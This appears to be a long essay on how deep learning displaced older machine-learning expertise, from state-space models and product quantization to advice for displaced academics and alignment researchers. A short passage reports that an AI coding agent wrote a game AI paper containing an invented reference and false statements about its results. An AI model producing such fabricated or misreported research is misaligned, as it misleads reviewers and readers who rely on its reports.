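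The gap between the kernel and a finite network can be much smaller. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) calculated the kernel for infinitely wide convolutional networks. Its accuracy came within 6 percentage points of the matching finite network's on the same photographs, after they removed some standard training aids from the finite network. Theorists also disagree about what the kernel theory leaves out. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features can be defined that change during lazy training, while *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) explains that other ways of scaling an infinitely wide network avoid lazy training. The kernel remains useful even to those who reject lazy training as an explanation. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that deep learning theorists define feature learning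 as a change in the kernel during training.

### Double descent and a rule that failed

The worry about local minima was not the only theoretical expectation that turned out to be wrong. Statisticians divide a model's expected squared error on new data into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Large neural networks often fitted their training data exactly and still did well on new data. This contradicted the textbook expectation that variance, which is how much a model's predictions would change with a different training sample, grows with the model's flexibility. By that reasoning, a model flexible enough to fit its training data exactly, mistakes included, should do badly on new data.

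*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin et al., 2018) proposed a curve that covers both cases. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as the textbooks said, until the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly. Beyond that point the error falls again, so the curve is called double descent.

A small example shows how extra weights can help. Suppose the right answer is always 0, but one training example is mislabeled 1. A model with a single weight multiplies it by one measurement, which is 0.1 for this example. The weight has to be 10 to match the label, so the model predicts 10 for a new example that measures 1. Now suppose the model has a second weight for another measurement, which is 1 for the training example and 0.1 for the new one. Gradient descent from zero finds weights of about 0.1 and 0.99.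 These also fit the mistaken label exactly, but the model now predicts only 0.2 for the new example.

The equation that splits a model's error into bias and variance still holds, but the assumption that variance must keep rising as a model grows has failed. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), a thesis that calls for textbooks to be updated, warns that a falling test error does not rule out rising variance, because bias can fall faster than variance rises. Researchers have to measure the two separately, which takes classical statistical skill.

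Some specialists had less reason to be surprised by double descent. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites related work from as early as 1989, and Jacot and colleagues note that kernel methods can also fit random labels and yet do well on real data. The revision of the classical account is also open to dispute. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) calls for rethinking how researchers count parameters, and if the number of weights is a poor measure of flexibility, more of the classical account may survive. Either way, a statistician who avoided large networks because of the textbook rule would have made a mistake, but the same training was useful for working out why it was one.

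### What lost value fastest

Expertise in a single method lost value quickly when new systems dropped the component it applied to. People who knew how to tune phrase reordering or design edge histograms could not use those skills in an end-to-end network. Expertise in speech decoders lasted longer because hybrid recognisers still needed them.

Edouard Oyallon's handcrafted method remained useful for studying neural networks after it had lost to them on accuracy. In 2015 he and Stéphane Mallat published a way of describing images with fixed mathematical formulas, which reached 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Oyallon and his co-authors later used that score as a point of comparison in their study of lazy training, in which a network's weights barely change. The lazy networks scored well below 82.3%, while the best ordinary network reached 91.0%. Oyallon also later helped test why decision trees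 beat neural networks on tabular data.

There is less evidence about engineering. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed researchers who disagreed about how much skill it takes to train a larger model. One called it "super simple" once you have the processor, while others thought people underestimated the work and considered engineering teams a major resource. Reading code helped Musgrave and colleagues find a setting in the software for one 2019 paper that the paper never mentioned, although its authors credited the setting with two extra points on the bird photographs.

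Knowledge of the data was useful mainly for checking other people's results. Researchers needed it to notice that a test set contained too many popular films, or that a model could also get a question about bias wrong because it reasoned poorly.

### Value to the field and reward to the person

A skill can be valuable to a field without bringing much reward to the person who has it. The recommender papers passed review at leading conferences despite weak comparisons, so their authors were rewarded for gains that would have disappeared under better evaluation. Gururaja and colleagues heard from interviewees that benchmark improvements were the only results in natural language processing that reviewers accepted without further justification. Interviewees also agreed that the field had long undervalued work on data, though it was gaining respect.

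Bao and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals and conferences accept a new approach sooner than funding bodies do. A researcher could therefore find new work easier to publish and harder to fund, regardless of its value to other scientists.

AI agents now do much of the routine coding and experimentation in machine learning, which may lower the value of skills that survived the earlier changes. Musgrave and colleagues planned 200 tuning runs for each loss on each set of images, about 8,400 in all. In 2020, the ability to organise such a comparison was an advantage, but an agent can now write the code, start the runs and tabulate the results. Evaluation researchers already delegate some of their work to language models. Desai and colleagues used them to help write data-processing code, and Bean and colleagues used one to screen 2,189 articles before people read the remaining 522.

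In both studies, people still decided what to compare and what counted as a fair test. The earlier changes are a poor guide to how long that will last, because neural networks replaced parts of the systems researchers built, while agents can take over some of the research itself.

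## Older ideas that returned inside deep learning

Deep learning researchers have taken up several older ideas again, including kernel theory. Some of the newest language models rely on an equation from control theory, and the databases that supply them with documents often use a compression method that vision researchers devised for SIFT descriptors. Specialists in an idea did not always benefit from its return. Some brought it back themselves, but in other cases newcomers borrowed or reinvented it.

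### State-space models

Control engineers use state-space models to track changing systems, such as an aircraft in flight. The model sums up the past in a list of numbers, the state *h*, which changes with the input *x* and determines the output *y*:

*h*′(*t*) = *A* *h*(*t*) + *B* *x*(*t*)

*y*(*t*) = *C* *h*(*t*)

Text arrives one piece at a time, so a language model needs a step-by-step version. If the state is a single number, this is

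*h*ₜ = *a* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b* *x*ₜ, with *y*ₜ = *c* *h*ₜ

Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* and *c* are 1, and the inputs are 1, 0, 0 and 4. The states are then 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 4.125. The last output, 4.125, also equals 4 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.125, so the model is equivalent to a sliding filter with weights 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. During training, a graphics processor can apply this filter to every position at once. To generate text, the model can switch to the step-by-step version and store only the latest state, whereas a transformer stores information about every earlier word piece.

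Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, made this practical in a deep network called S4. It scored 88% on a test with sequences of 16,384 steps, where every earlier model had done no better than guessing. Much depended on the matrix *A*. In a forerunner of S4 that received handwritten digits one pixel at a time, a random *A* gave 60% accuracy and a special matrix raised this to 98%. Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020), in *HiPPO*, had derived that matrix by working out how a fixed number of coefficients could best summarise a signal's whole history. Voelker, Kajić and Eliasmith (2019), in *Legendre Memory Units*, had already found a closely related formula through research on models of biological neurons.

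It was still worse than transformers on text. S4 treats every input in the same way, so it cannot decide to remember a name and ignore a filler word. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, therefore let each input set the model's step size, Δ. In simplified form,

*h*ₜ = e^(−Δₜ) *h*ₜ₋₁ + Δₜ *B* *x*ₜ

If the network gives a filler word a Δ of 0.01, the state keeps 99% of its contents and the word barely changes it. If the network gives a name a Δ of 3, the state keeps only 5% of its contents and the name changes it strongly. The filter trick no longer works because the weights now depend on the input, so Gu and Dao wrote a program that computes the steps efficiently in the processor's fast memory. Their Mamba model with three billion weights matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

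A state of fixed size can still lose details. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) looks for further reasons Mamba has trouble retrieving earlier information. Many developers therefore combine state-space layers with attention. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes language models with many layers of Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, and only a few attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion weights. In NVIDIA's own test, reported in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a smaller model produced 2.34 times as much text per second as a similar-sized Qwen3.5 model. That figure does not isolate the effect of the state-space layers, because NVIDIA also compressed the weights and trained the model to draft several word pieces at once.

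Gu, Goel and Ré worked in a computer science department, and Gu and Dao credit control theory by citing Rudolf Kalman's 1960 work. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) continued the borrowing in *Mamba-3*, where they adapted the trapezoidal rule, a classical way to approximate an integral, and used complex numbers in the state. They point out that these changes follow naturally from the state-space view but not from other common ways of describing such networks. With complex numbers, the model could solve arithmetic tasks on which Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

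### Product quantization and VLAD

Image search programs in 2010 had to store millions or billions of SIFT descriptors. Each descriptor had 128 numbers and took 512 bytes at four bytes per number. Jégou, Douze and Schmid reduced this to eight bytes in *Product Quantization for Nearest Neighbor Search* (2011).

Their program splits the descriptor into eight parts of 16 numbers each. It has already clustered a set of examples to find 256 typical versions of each part, so for each part it stores only the number of the closest version, which fits in one byte. A billion descriptors then need 8 gigabytes instead of 512. The eight lists contain only 2,048 typical parts, but these combine into 256⁸, or about 18 billion billion, different descriptors, which would not fit in all the computer memory on Earth if they were listed in full.

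To search, the program compares each part of the query with that part's 256 typical versions and stores the 2,048 squared distances in a table. It can then estimate the distance to any stored descriptor by adding eight numbers from the table. The estimate is slightly wrong, so the program sometimes misses the true nearest neighbour.

The same group also shortened the description of a whole image. Their method, VLAD, simplifies the Fisher vector by adding up the differences between the descriptors in each cluster and its centre. For the earlier Fisher vector example, with a centre of 10, patches that measure 12 and 12 give a total of 4, and so do patches that measure 8 and 16. VLAD therefore loses the information about spread, but its descriptions are small. *Aggregating local descriptors into a compact image representation* reports that 20 bytes per image were enough to match the accuracy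 of a bag of visual words, and that searching 10 million images took about 50 milliseconds. Perronnin, who had co-invented Fisher vectors, joined the group for a longer version, *Aggregating local image descriptors into compact codes* (Jégou, Perronnin and colleagues, 2012). In 2016 other vision researchers rebuilt VLAD as a trainable network layer for recognising places in photographs.

Product quantization also works on numbers that don't come from SIFT. A neural network that turns a passage of text into 768 numbers creates the same storage problem, because those numbers take up 3,072 bytes. A 64-byte code is 48 times smaller. Matthijs Douze and Hervé Jégou moved to Facebook's AI laboratory and worked on Faiss, a search library that Facebook released in 2017. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024) report in *The Faiss library* that Faiss has been downloaded six million times and that leading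 vendors of vector databases either use it or have reimplemented its algorithms. Dense retrievers use such databases to find passages for language models. Newer codes are slightly more accurate than product quantization, but they take longer to compute.

The inventors also kept improving the method. In *Polysemous codes*, Douze, Jégou and Perronnin (2016) arranged the codes so that a quick comparison of their bits rules out most of the stored vectors before the program estimates any distances. Jégou had come to vision after a doctorate in compression and error-correcting codes, according to Kyutai (2023), the French AI laboratory whose founding team he later joined.

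### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A translation system that always picks its most probable output can make strange choices, such as the empty translations that Stahlberg and Byrne found in 2019. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead chooses the output *y* that is most similar, on average, to everything the model might have produced. It maximises

Σ_y′ *P*(*y*′ | *x*) × *U*(*y*, *y*′)

where *x* is the input and *U* measures how similar two outputs are. Take the Spanish sentence "el gato negro duerme" and some invented probabilities. Let *U* be the number of words that two translations share, divided by the number of different words in the pair, with a score of 1 for two empty translations.

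| Translation | Probability | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| the black cat sleeps | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| the black cat is sleeping | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| a black cat sleeps | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The empty translation is the most probable because the sensible ones split 70% of the probability among themselves. The new rule lets each sensible translation raise the others' scores, so it selects "the black cat sleeps".

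Vaibhava Goel and Bill Byrne described a version of the method for speech recognition in 2000 that used word errors instead of similarity. Byrne and Shankar Kumar applied the method to statistical translation in 2004. Most early neural translators went back to searching for the most probable output, and Byrne then helped show how badly this search could go wrong.

In *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Bryan Eikema and Wilker Aziz had a neural network generate translations at random and compared them with one another. They found that considering more candidates did not make the results worse, whereas it does in the usual search. Aziz had previously worked on phrase-based translation, so people who knew the older field were partly responsible for this return. *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition*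 (2025) brought the method back to speech, and *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) combined it with another idea from statistical translation.

Other researchers reinvented minimum Bayes risk decoding. In a technique known as self-consistency, a language model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem and gives the most common final answer. Amanda Bertsch and colleagues show in *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) that this is minimum Bayes risk decoding with a utility *U* of 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones. They found several recent methods of this kind whose inventors had not mentioned the older work.

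### Finite-state machines and n-grams

A finite-state machine moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. Speech specialists used large ones to combine pronunciations with word sequences, and programmers now use small ones to make a language model's output follow a format.

Suppose a program needs a percentage, written as one or more digits followed by a "%" sign. For the first word piece, the language model gives the word "about" a probability of 0.5, "42" 0.3, "7%" 0.1 and "%" 0.1. The machine at first allows only pieces that begin with a digit, so the program sets the probabilities of "about" and "%" to zero and rescales the other two to 0.75 for "42" and 0.25 for "7%". If the program picks "42", the machine moves to a state that also allows "%". The output will always have the right form, although the number may be wrong.

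Brandon Willard and Rémi Louf published an efficient version in 2023 that works out in advance which word pieces each state allows. In 2024, Terry Koo, Frederick Liu and Luheng He of Google described another based on the theory of finite-state machines that speech researchers had relied on. Koo had written his doctoral thesis on parsing, one of the tasks that language models took over.

Word-sequence counts, or n-grams, have also returned. Google's 2007 system stored fixed-length sequences, while *Infini-gram* (2024) covers a trillion word pieces of text and sets no limit on length. For each prediction, it finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs somewhere in the collection. If "cat sat on the" is the longest match and "mat" follows it in three of four cases, the estimate for "mat" is 0.75. If a neural model's estimate is 0.4, an average that gives the count-based estimate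 a weight of 0.2 is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.47. Such averages predicted text better than the neural models alone.

The first author, Jiacheng Liu, was a doctoral student, and none of the coauthors had built the large n-gram systems of the 2000s. The Allen Institute for AI now uses the same search engine to show which passages of OLMo's training data match the model's output.

### Conditional random fields on neural taggers

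Some returns lasted only a few years. Entity recognisers label each word as the start or continuation of a name, and a conditional random field, a statistical model from 2001, scores the labels of a sentence together:

score = Σₜ [ *u*(*y*ₜ) + *T*(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ) ]

Here *u* scores each label by itself and *T* scores each pair of neighbouring labels. For "Paris Hilton", suppose "Paris" scores 2 as the start of a place and 1.5 as the start of a person, and "Hilton" scores 1 as the continuation of a place and 3 as the continuation of a person. Picking the highest-scoring label for each word would start a place and continue a person, which is impossible. If *T* is −5 for such a pair and 0 for a consistent one, the totals are 0 for the impossible pair, 3 for a place and 4.5 for a person.

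In 2015 and 2016, several groups put this model on top of recurrent networks, which supplied the values of *u*, and it became a standard design for entity recognition. In 2018 BERT's developers left it out and still came close to the best result. BERT uses the whole sentence to label each word, so the labels rarely conflict even though it predicts them separately. The part model that Girshick and colleagues rewrote as a network fell out of use about as quickly, for much the same reason.

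### Who benefits when an idea returns

Of these ideas, only product quantization clearly helped its inventors' careers when it returned. Minimum Bayes risk decoding helped some specialists, such as Byrne, but others reinvented it without crediting them. Machine learning researchers brought state-space models into deep learning, and control engineers had not lost their field to neural networks.

In each case, the people who benefited could also work with current neural systems. Knowing the older idea helped, but waiting for it to return would have been a poor plan, since about 20 years passed between Goel and Byrne's paper and the revival of their method in neural translation. Ideas that returned are also easier to notice than those that didn't, such as phrase reordering models and methods for adjusting Gaussians to a speaker, which have had no comparable revival.

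### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

*The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019), is the best-known account of which ideas last. Sutton argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers build in their own knowledge because it helps during a typical project, when their computers don't get much faster. Over longer periods, computation becomes so much cheaper that search and learning overtake the methods built on human knowledge. His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision.

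In speech, Sutton counts hidden Markov models among the winners because they had outperformed systems built on rules about words and the vocal tract. The Gaussian-mixture specialists who lost to deep networks had therefore already won once, in a way consistent with his lesson. Sutton overstates the case when he describes SIFT features as discarded, since people who reconstruct scenes in 3D were still using them.

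The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. People still designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears, and collected and labelled the training images. He added that any comparison should count all the resources a solution uses, including energy. Max Welling, a machine learning professor in Amsterdam, objected the same year that human knowledge has to make up for scarce data, however fast the computers are. TabPFN's artificial tables are a partial answer to Welling, though designing them also took human knowledge.

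Minimum Bayes risk decoding fits Sutton's account best, since it uses extra computation to get better answers from the same model. State-space models fit less neatly. Researchers needed the special matrix to make S4's forerunner work, but Mamba-2 replaced the whole matrix with a single number for each state. The trapezoidal rule gave Mamba-3 a useful form for its equation. In theory, one setting in the rule should stay close to one half for the approximation to be accurate, but Lahoti and colleagues found that the model did better when it could learn the setting freely.

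Product quantization went through a similar change. Jégou and colleagues advised against mixing up the numbers in a SIFT descriptor before splitting it, because the descriptor's design places related measurements side by side. The numbers from a neural network have no such order, so Faiss can learn from data how to rearrange them. But product quantization is mainly meant to save memory and computation, which supports Brooks's point about cost. Output formats are a weaker counterexample. A handwritten rule guarantees the form of an answer, which training cannot do, but the rule restricts what a system produces, while Sutton's claim is about making systems more capable.

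Sutton's lesson is hard to apply in advance. Google's huge n-gram language models of 2007 were much like what he would later recommend, but neural networks overtook them by making better use of data and computation. A researcher who had already drawn Sutton's conclusion in 2007 could have spent the next ten years working on n-grams.

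## Strategies proposed for academics displaced by large language models

After ChatGPT's release, several groups of academics published advice for researchers who could not afford to train a similar model, or whose research problem ChatGPT had just taken over. They based the advice mostly on experience and history, but much of it is specific enough to compare with what universities produced in 2025 and 2026.

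Togelius and Yannakakis, both professors who work on AI for video games, wrote *Choose Your Weapon* (2023) mainly for doctoral students and younger colleagues. It describes 13 options, from giving up on influential research to joining a company. Saphra and colleagues look for lessons in the years after Google's 2005 success in machine translation, when many academics also thought their work had become pointless. They argue that gaps in scale are temporary, that data is still scarce for many problems, that nobody has solved evaluation, and that speculative ideas still have room. Ignat, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Has It All Been Solved?*, list 45 research directions that they considered beyond language models. They belonged to a laboratory at the University of Michigan, and most were students.

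### Competing at scale

Togelius and Yannakakis doubted that a university laboratory could compete directly with companies. They cited a program that learned to make a diamond pickaxe in the game Minecraft. Its training took nine days on 720 graphics processors and cost a few hundred thousand dollars. A $50,000 grant would not pay for one such run, and most experiments fail the first time. Staffing is a less obvious problem, because doctoral students need several first-author papers within a few years. A large model takes many people months or years of work, and only one of them can be first author.

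Swiss universities got around the first obstacle by working together on a national supercomputer. In September 2025 they released Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion word pieces in more than 1,000 languages. Training the larger version took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming the usual six operations per weight for each word piece. Four A100 processors running at top speed would need about 160 years to do this.

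Apertus is fully open, meaning that its training data, code and recipes are public as well as its weights. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the smaller model in the next version followed instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight ones. But they acknowledge that fully open models in general still trail open-weight models, and that the most capable models are proprietary. The gap with open-weight models may be narrower for small models. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), a fully open model that uses 2.8 billion weights at a time matched or beat open-weight models of similar size.

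Staffing remains a problem for large academic projects. More than 100 people worked on Apertus 1.5, and its report lists the members of each group in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. A tenured professor loses little by being one name among so many, but a student also needs a separate study, such as the one Raphael Kreft, a member of the core team, wrote on whether a model benefits from training on images alone before training on images with text.

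Saphra and colleagues give a historical reason to expect the gap in scale to close. Commercial systems dominated translation into English until 2013, when an academic group won convincingly on modest hardware, thanks largely to the KenLM software. Each equal gain in quality had required doubling the training text. Once Google had used most of the available text, further gains became expensive, and well-funded researchers moved to problems where progress was easier. Meanwhile, hardware became cheaper and software improved.

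The parallel holds only for a fixed target, such as BERT, which was once out of reach for many small laboratories and now runs on a laptop. But Besiroglu and colleagues found that the computation for a typical model has grown much faster than Moore's law. Saphra and colleagues themselves note that the language models of 2005 were rarely products in their own right, whereas today's earn money directly, which gives companies a reason to keep spending. Even in translation, academics took eight years to catch up, longer than a doctorate usually takes, and neural systems replaced the technology about three years later.

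### Small experiments

Other proposed strategies involve working with small models or toy problems. Togelius and Yannakakis give the example of a behaviour-imitation method whose inventors showed its advantages using a very simple network on a toy navigation task. They warn that such work attracts less attention and funding, and that language is hard to scale down beyond a certain point.

Small models are well suited to controlled comparisons. In *Updates, January 2026*, the machine learning professor Colin Raffel (2026) describes a set of language models that his group made identical except for the tokenizer, the program that splits text into word pieces. Any difference in how the models handle misspelt or altered questions must therefore come from the tokenizer. The tools for such work are also getting easier to use. *OpenLanguageModel* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents free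 software from Plaksha University in India for training small models on a single graphics processor.

It is harder to know whether a result from a small model will hold for larger ones. Some researchers have tried training a network on strings of brackets before training it on text, hoping this would help it learn grammar. Every bracket must eventually close, but different kinds may overlap, as in ( [ ) ]. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the idea on a model with three billion weights and found that a benefit remained, but not the grammatical one. On a test of verbatim recall, the brackets had one effect in two training runs and the opposite effect in a third, so a single run could have misled the researchers. By Khandelwal and colleagues' estimates, one run of roughly that size takes more than two months on four A100s. Academics may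 therefore have to rely on someone with a bigger budget to check whether the result of a small experiment holds for larger models.

Language models have also made small experiments much quicker to run. *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse* (Raffel, 2026) describes how Raffel asked Gemini to write, debug and launch some experiments. This took 15 minutes and cost less than a dollar, and Raffel estimates that he or a student would have needed a day or two. The machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos used to ask a student to quickly test a new idea, and now gets a first answer from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (quoted in Willison, 2026).

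Professors with more ideas than time gain most from this. Students may lose the short assignments that used to get them started. Raffel recalls a successful junior researcher who had decided that other people were smarter and so concentrated on running experiments quickly, a plan that would be much less likely to work now. Raffel expects a flood of mediocre papers and hopes that reviewers will respond by demanding larger contributions. Tran, in *PhD Resources*, already tells students that small benchmark gains are no longer enough.

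### Studying models that others have trained

Academics can also analyse existing models. Togelius and Yannakakis suggest looking for the mechanisms inside them, or finding ways to break them. Saphra and colleagues add that evaluation gets harder as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are subtle. Asking people which answer they prefer isn't a reliable test, because they tend to reward fluent writing even when it is less accurate, and in translation contests their judgments sometimes put A above B, B above C and C above A. Saphra and colleagues recommend testing whether a model's output helps someone do a concrete task, for instance by counting the corrections a translator has to make.

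*Artificial Hivemind*, a study from 2025, supports this strategy. Yejin Choi explained on The TWIML AI Podcast that she and her colleagues had asked several language models open-ended questions and found the answers strikingly similar, both when they asked one model repeatedly and when they compared models from different companies. Anatol Wegner notes that the study won a best paper award at NeurIPS. A group can investigate how existing models behave in this way without training a large model of its own.

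With closed models, though, researchers often cannot explain what they find. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a closed service may combine several language models with hidden steps before and after them, any of which could cause a behaviour. Downloadable weights remove much of that uncertainty, and Togelius (2025), in *Making AI Political*, considered open models almost as good as closed ones. But weights don't show what a model learned from. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) argues that open weights are not enough, and treats the fully open OLMo models as an important reference point for research.

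This is probably the most practical option for a fourth-year student, because it needs little hardware and one person can finish a study and be its first author. The main danger is that a company replaces the model before the paper appears, so a question about models in general is safer than one about a particular product.

### Neglected problems

Togelius and Yannakakis built their own careers on a niche, programs that generate game levels. Few people cared about the subject when they began, but it later proved useful for training other AI systems. They also recommend projects that a company would avoid to protect its reputation. Togelius once helped build a writing assistant that assumed its user wanted to sound like Chuck Tingle, an author of absurd satirical erotica. The aim was to question what such software treats as neutral English.

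By 2026, game AI research looked like a less safe niche for academics. In *Where we're at* (2026), a message to colleagues, Togelius reports telling Claude Code to invent, carry out and write up a game AI study in the style of Togelius and Yannakakis. This took about an hour. He found the paper boring and thin, but thought it had a decent chance of being accepted at game AI conferences.

Some colleagues disagreed. Matthew Guzdial replied that the results were not statistically significant. Peter Mawhorter listed 18 faults, then revealed that only six were definitely real, including an invented reference and false statements about the results. Mawhorter had invented most of the others, but a responsible author would have had to check for all of them. On this evidence, the agent had not replaced a careful specialist in May 2026, but a leading specialist had judged its work publishable, and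 the models have improved since.

To choose problems systematically, Ignat and colleagues started with ideas on sticky notes and kept those that could fill a doctoral thesis, did not depend on a paid service and could be done on a typical university laboratory's computers. They left out tasks that language models were already tackling but still did badly. The table compares some of their reasons with later evidence.

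| Research direction | Reason given in 2023 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | Models made obvious mistakes in arithmetic and logic | Models prove research-level theorems |
| Using general models for translation | Dedicated translation models did better | A general model won for 14 language pairs at WMT in 2025 |
| Combining text, images and sound | No efficient, effective method | Apertus 1.5 accepts all three |
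| Languages with little text | Too little training data | Tencent's score on 64 less widely used languages rose from 63.9 to 91.5 in one model generation |
| Learning language as efficiently as a child | Models needed far more data | Apertus 1.0 used 15 trillion word pieces |

A thesis often takes about five years, and some of the problems, reasoning most of all, changed beyond recognition before a student who chose one in 2023 could have finished. AI may also change mathematical theory, which had seemed a good refuge because it needs no graphics processors. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, the blogger siddevic imagines a single student using AI to produce hundreds or thousands of theorems during a doctorate, and asks what a theorist's unit of work should now be, since these could not all be separate papers.

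Working on problems that lack data has held up better as a strategy, as Saphra and colleagues expected. After 2005, translation researchers collected texts in Arabic dialects and, following the earthquake in Haiti, in Haitian Creole. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026), from a group of Portuguese universities and research institutes, presented a fully open model for European Portuguese. In speech recognition, Apertus 1.5 is strongest on long recordings and less widely used languages, while specialised systems remain ahead on English. Students can also have the advantages of knowing a language and being in contact with its speakers. Tencent's results suggest, though, that companies will soon work on these languages too.

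The evidence for speculative work is more mixed. Saphra and colleagues recall that Holger Schwenk and others put a neural language model into a translation system in 2006, almost a decade before the idea caught on. Over the same period, many researchers tried to build grammar and meaning into statistical translation, but none of that work produced a lasting invention. Saphra and colleagues remark that many people still built long careers in areas now forgotten. Good timing is also hard to plan. In a 2025 keynote abstract published by NYU, co-author Kyunghyun Cho attributed some of his choices of research problem to "pure serendipity".

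### Joining or founding a company

Togelius and Yannakakis co-founded modl.ai, a company that serves the games industry. They write that start-ups offer real data and a more direct effect on an industry, but usually have to show a product within about two years, which leaves little time for research. Both publish far more with their university teams. Famous professors can raise much more than the few million dollars Togelius and Yannakakis describe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in a newsletter that Choi and Carlos Guestrin, both Stanford professors, raised $110 million for their company Noeri.

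Joining a company is easier for a student than starting one, but Cho explains in *i sensed anxiety and frustration at NeurIPS'24* (2024) why getting hired had also become harder. In the 2010s, companies hired people with doctorates in neural networks to prepare for a future change, and often let them choose their own research. Once language models became products, companies needed steady improvements more than new ideas. Graduates with bachelor's or master's degrees could often make these improvements, since universities now taught the skills. Many doctoral students had started their degrees with the earlier jobs in mind. Cho still saw demand for other specialities, such as estimating uncertainty, in the drug-design group where he also works.

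Cho, Saphra and colleagues had argued that plenty of research remained to be done. Cho's later essay does not contradict this, because a field can have many good problems but few jobs for the people who want to solve them. He could not think of a remedy and apologised to the students.

### Who can afford the risk

Togelius and Yannakakis observe that it is easiest to be a rebel at the start of a career or after getting tenure. A fourth-year student is in neither position, and may have no thesis and no time to begin another if a risky project fails, while a tenured professor would lose some time. Togelius and Yannakakis therefore ask universities to reward worthwhile failures and to stop requiring grants for hiring and promotion. Without such changes, a student would be wise to combine a risky idea with a smaller study that is likely to produce a result either way.

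Most of the options also assume that people will still do the research. At a NeurIPS panel in December 2025, Togelius told researchers who planned to replace humans throughout science that their work was evil. He did not object to tools that help scientists, but did not know how to get them without also getting systems that replace scientists.

Nearly all of this advice comes from people who stayed in research. Togelius and Yannakakis acknowledge that their own positions are secure, and the Michigan students were still enrolled when they wrote theirs. Someone who spent three years on a neglected problem and then left might judge the same strategy differently. Researchers could use the Michigan list to test the advice, because it was written in 2023, before anyone knew how its 45 directions would turn out. They could trace the students who chose each direction that year, including those who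 never published on it, and compare their outcomes with those of students who worked on language models.

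## How far these cases apply to AI alignment researchers

Deep learning made many skills obsolete, but most of the specialists who left a clear record kept working, usually after learning to use neural networks. Alignment researchers have since developed their own skills for working with large language models. If developers start building AI systems differently, some of those skills might become obsolete too, but the past cases suggest that alignment researchers would keep much of their other knowledge and mostly find a place in the changed field. A few, such as Samuel Bowman and Julian Michael, have already been through one such change in NLP. Whether the rest would fare similarly depends on how well the past cases represent the new one.

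### Reference classes and their conditions

Reference-class reasoning means predicting a new case from how similar cases turned out, then adjusting for whatever is unusual about it. For example, a doctoral student can usually predict how long a thesis will take more accurately by asking how long earlier theses in the department took than by adding up the time planned for each chapter, because a plan leaves out unforeseen delays. The method works well if there are many independent cases, the forecaster counts the students who gave up as well as those who finished, and the old and new theses are alike in whatever determines how long they take.

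The history of deep learning meets these conditions poorly. Speech, vision, translation and NLP look like four cases, but they shared a technology and many of the same people, and success in one field made neural networks more credible in the next. Statisticians have a formula for how much such overlap costs. If the outcomes of *n* cases all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of

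*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*)

independent cases. Nobody has measured *ρ* here, but if it were 0.6, the four fields would count as 1.4 cases, and a fifth field that adopted neural networks would raise this only to 1.5.

Nobody knows how the whole group fared, either. Jurgens's study left out the 23% of established NLP researchers who had no later NLP paper in the venues he tracked. Even if all the others did well, the share of the whole group who did well could be anywhere from 77% to 100%. The interviews and biographies are even more biased because they mostly feature people who stayed prominent.

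The answer also depends on how broad a comparison group one uses. Papers that marked a change of direction did slightly better than others in machine learning after 2012, but such papers usually do worse in science as a whole. Alignment researchers belong to both groups, so the two comparisons support opposite conclusions about whether they should change direction.

### Tests, hybrids and money

The 2012 ImageNet contest clearly showed vision specialists that a neural network had beaten their methods. Alignment researchers have no comparable test of their central question, which is how a system will behave once it is powerful enough to do serious harm. They have safety benchmarks, but Desai and colleagues found that these often conflict. Alignment researchers could therefore take longer to notice that a new kind of system had made their methods useless, and they could dispute it more easily.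 Employers and funders would also find it harder to tell who had adapted well.

Speech researchers kept their decoders for years while they learned about neural networks. Alignment researchers may also be able to keep some of their methods while they learn about a new kind of AI, because it might include a language model as one of its parts, or developers might use language models they already understand to help train and supervise it. But a company could also change its systems from one release to the next without telling outsiders how.

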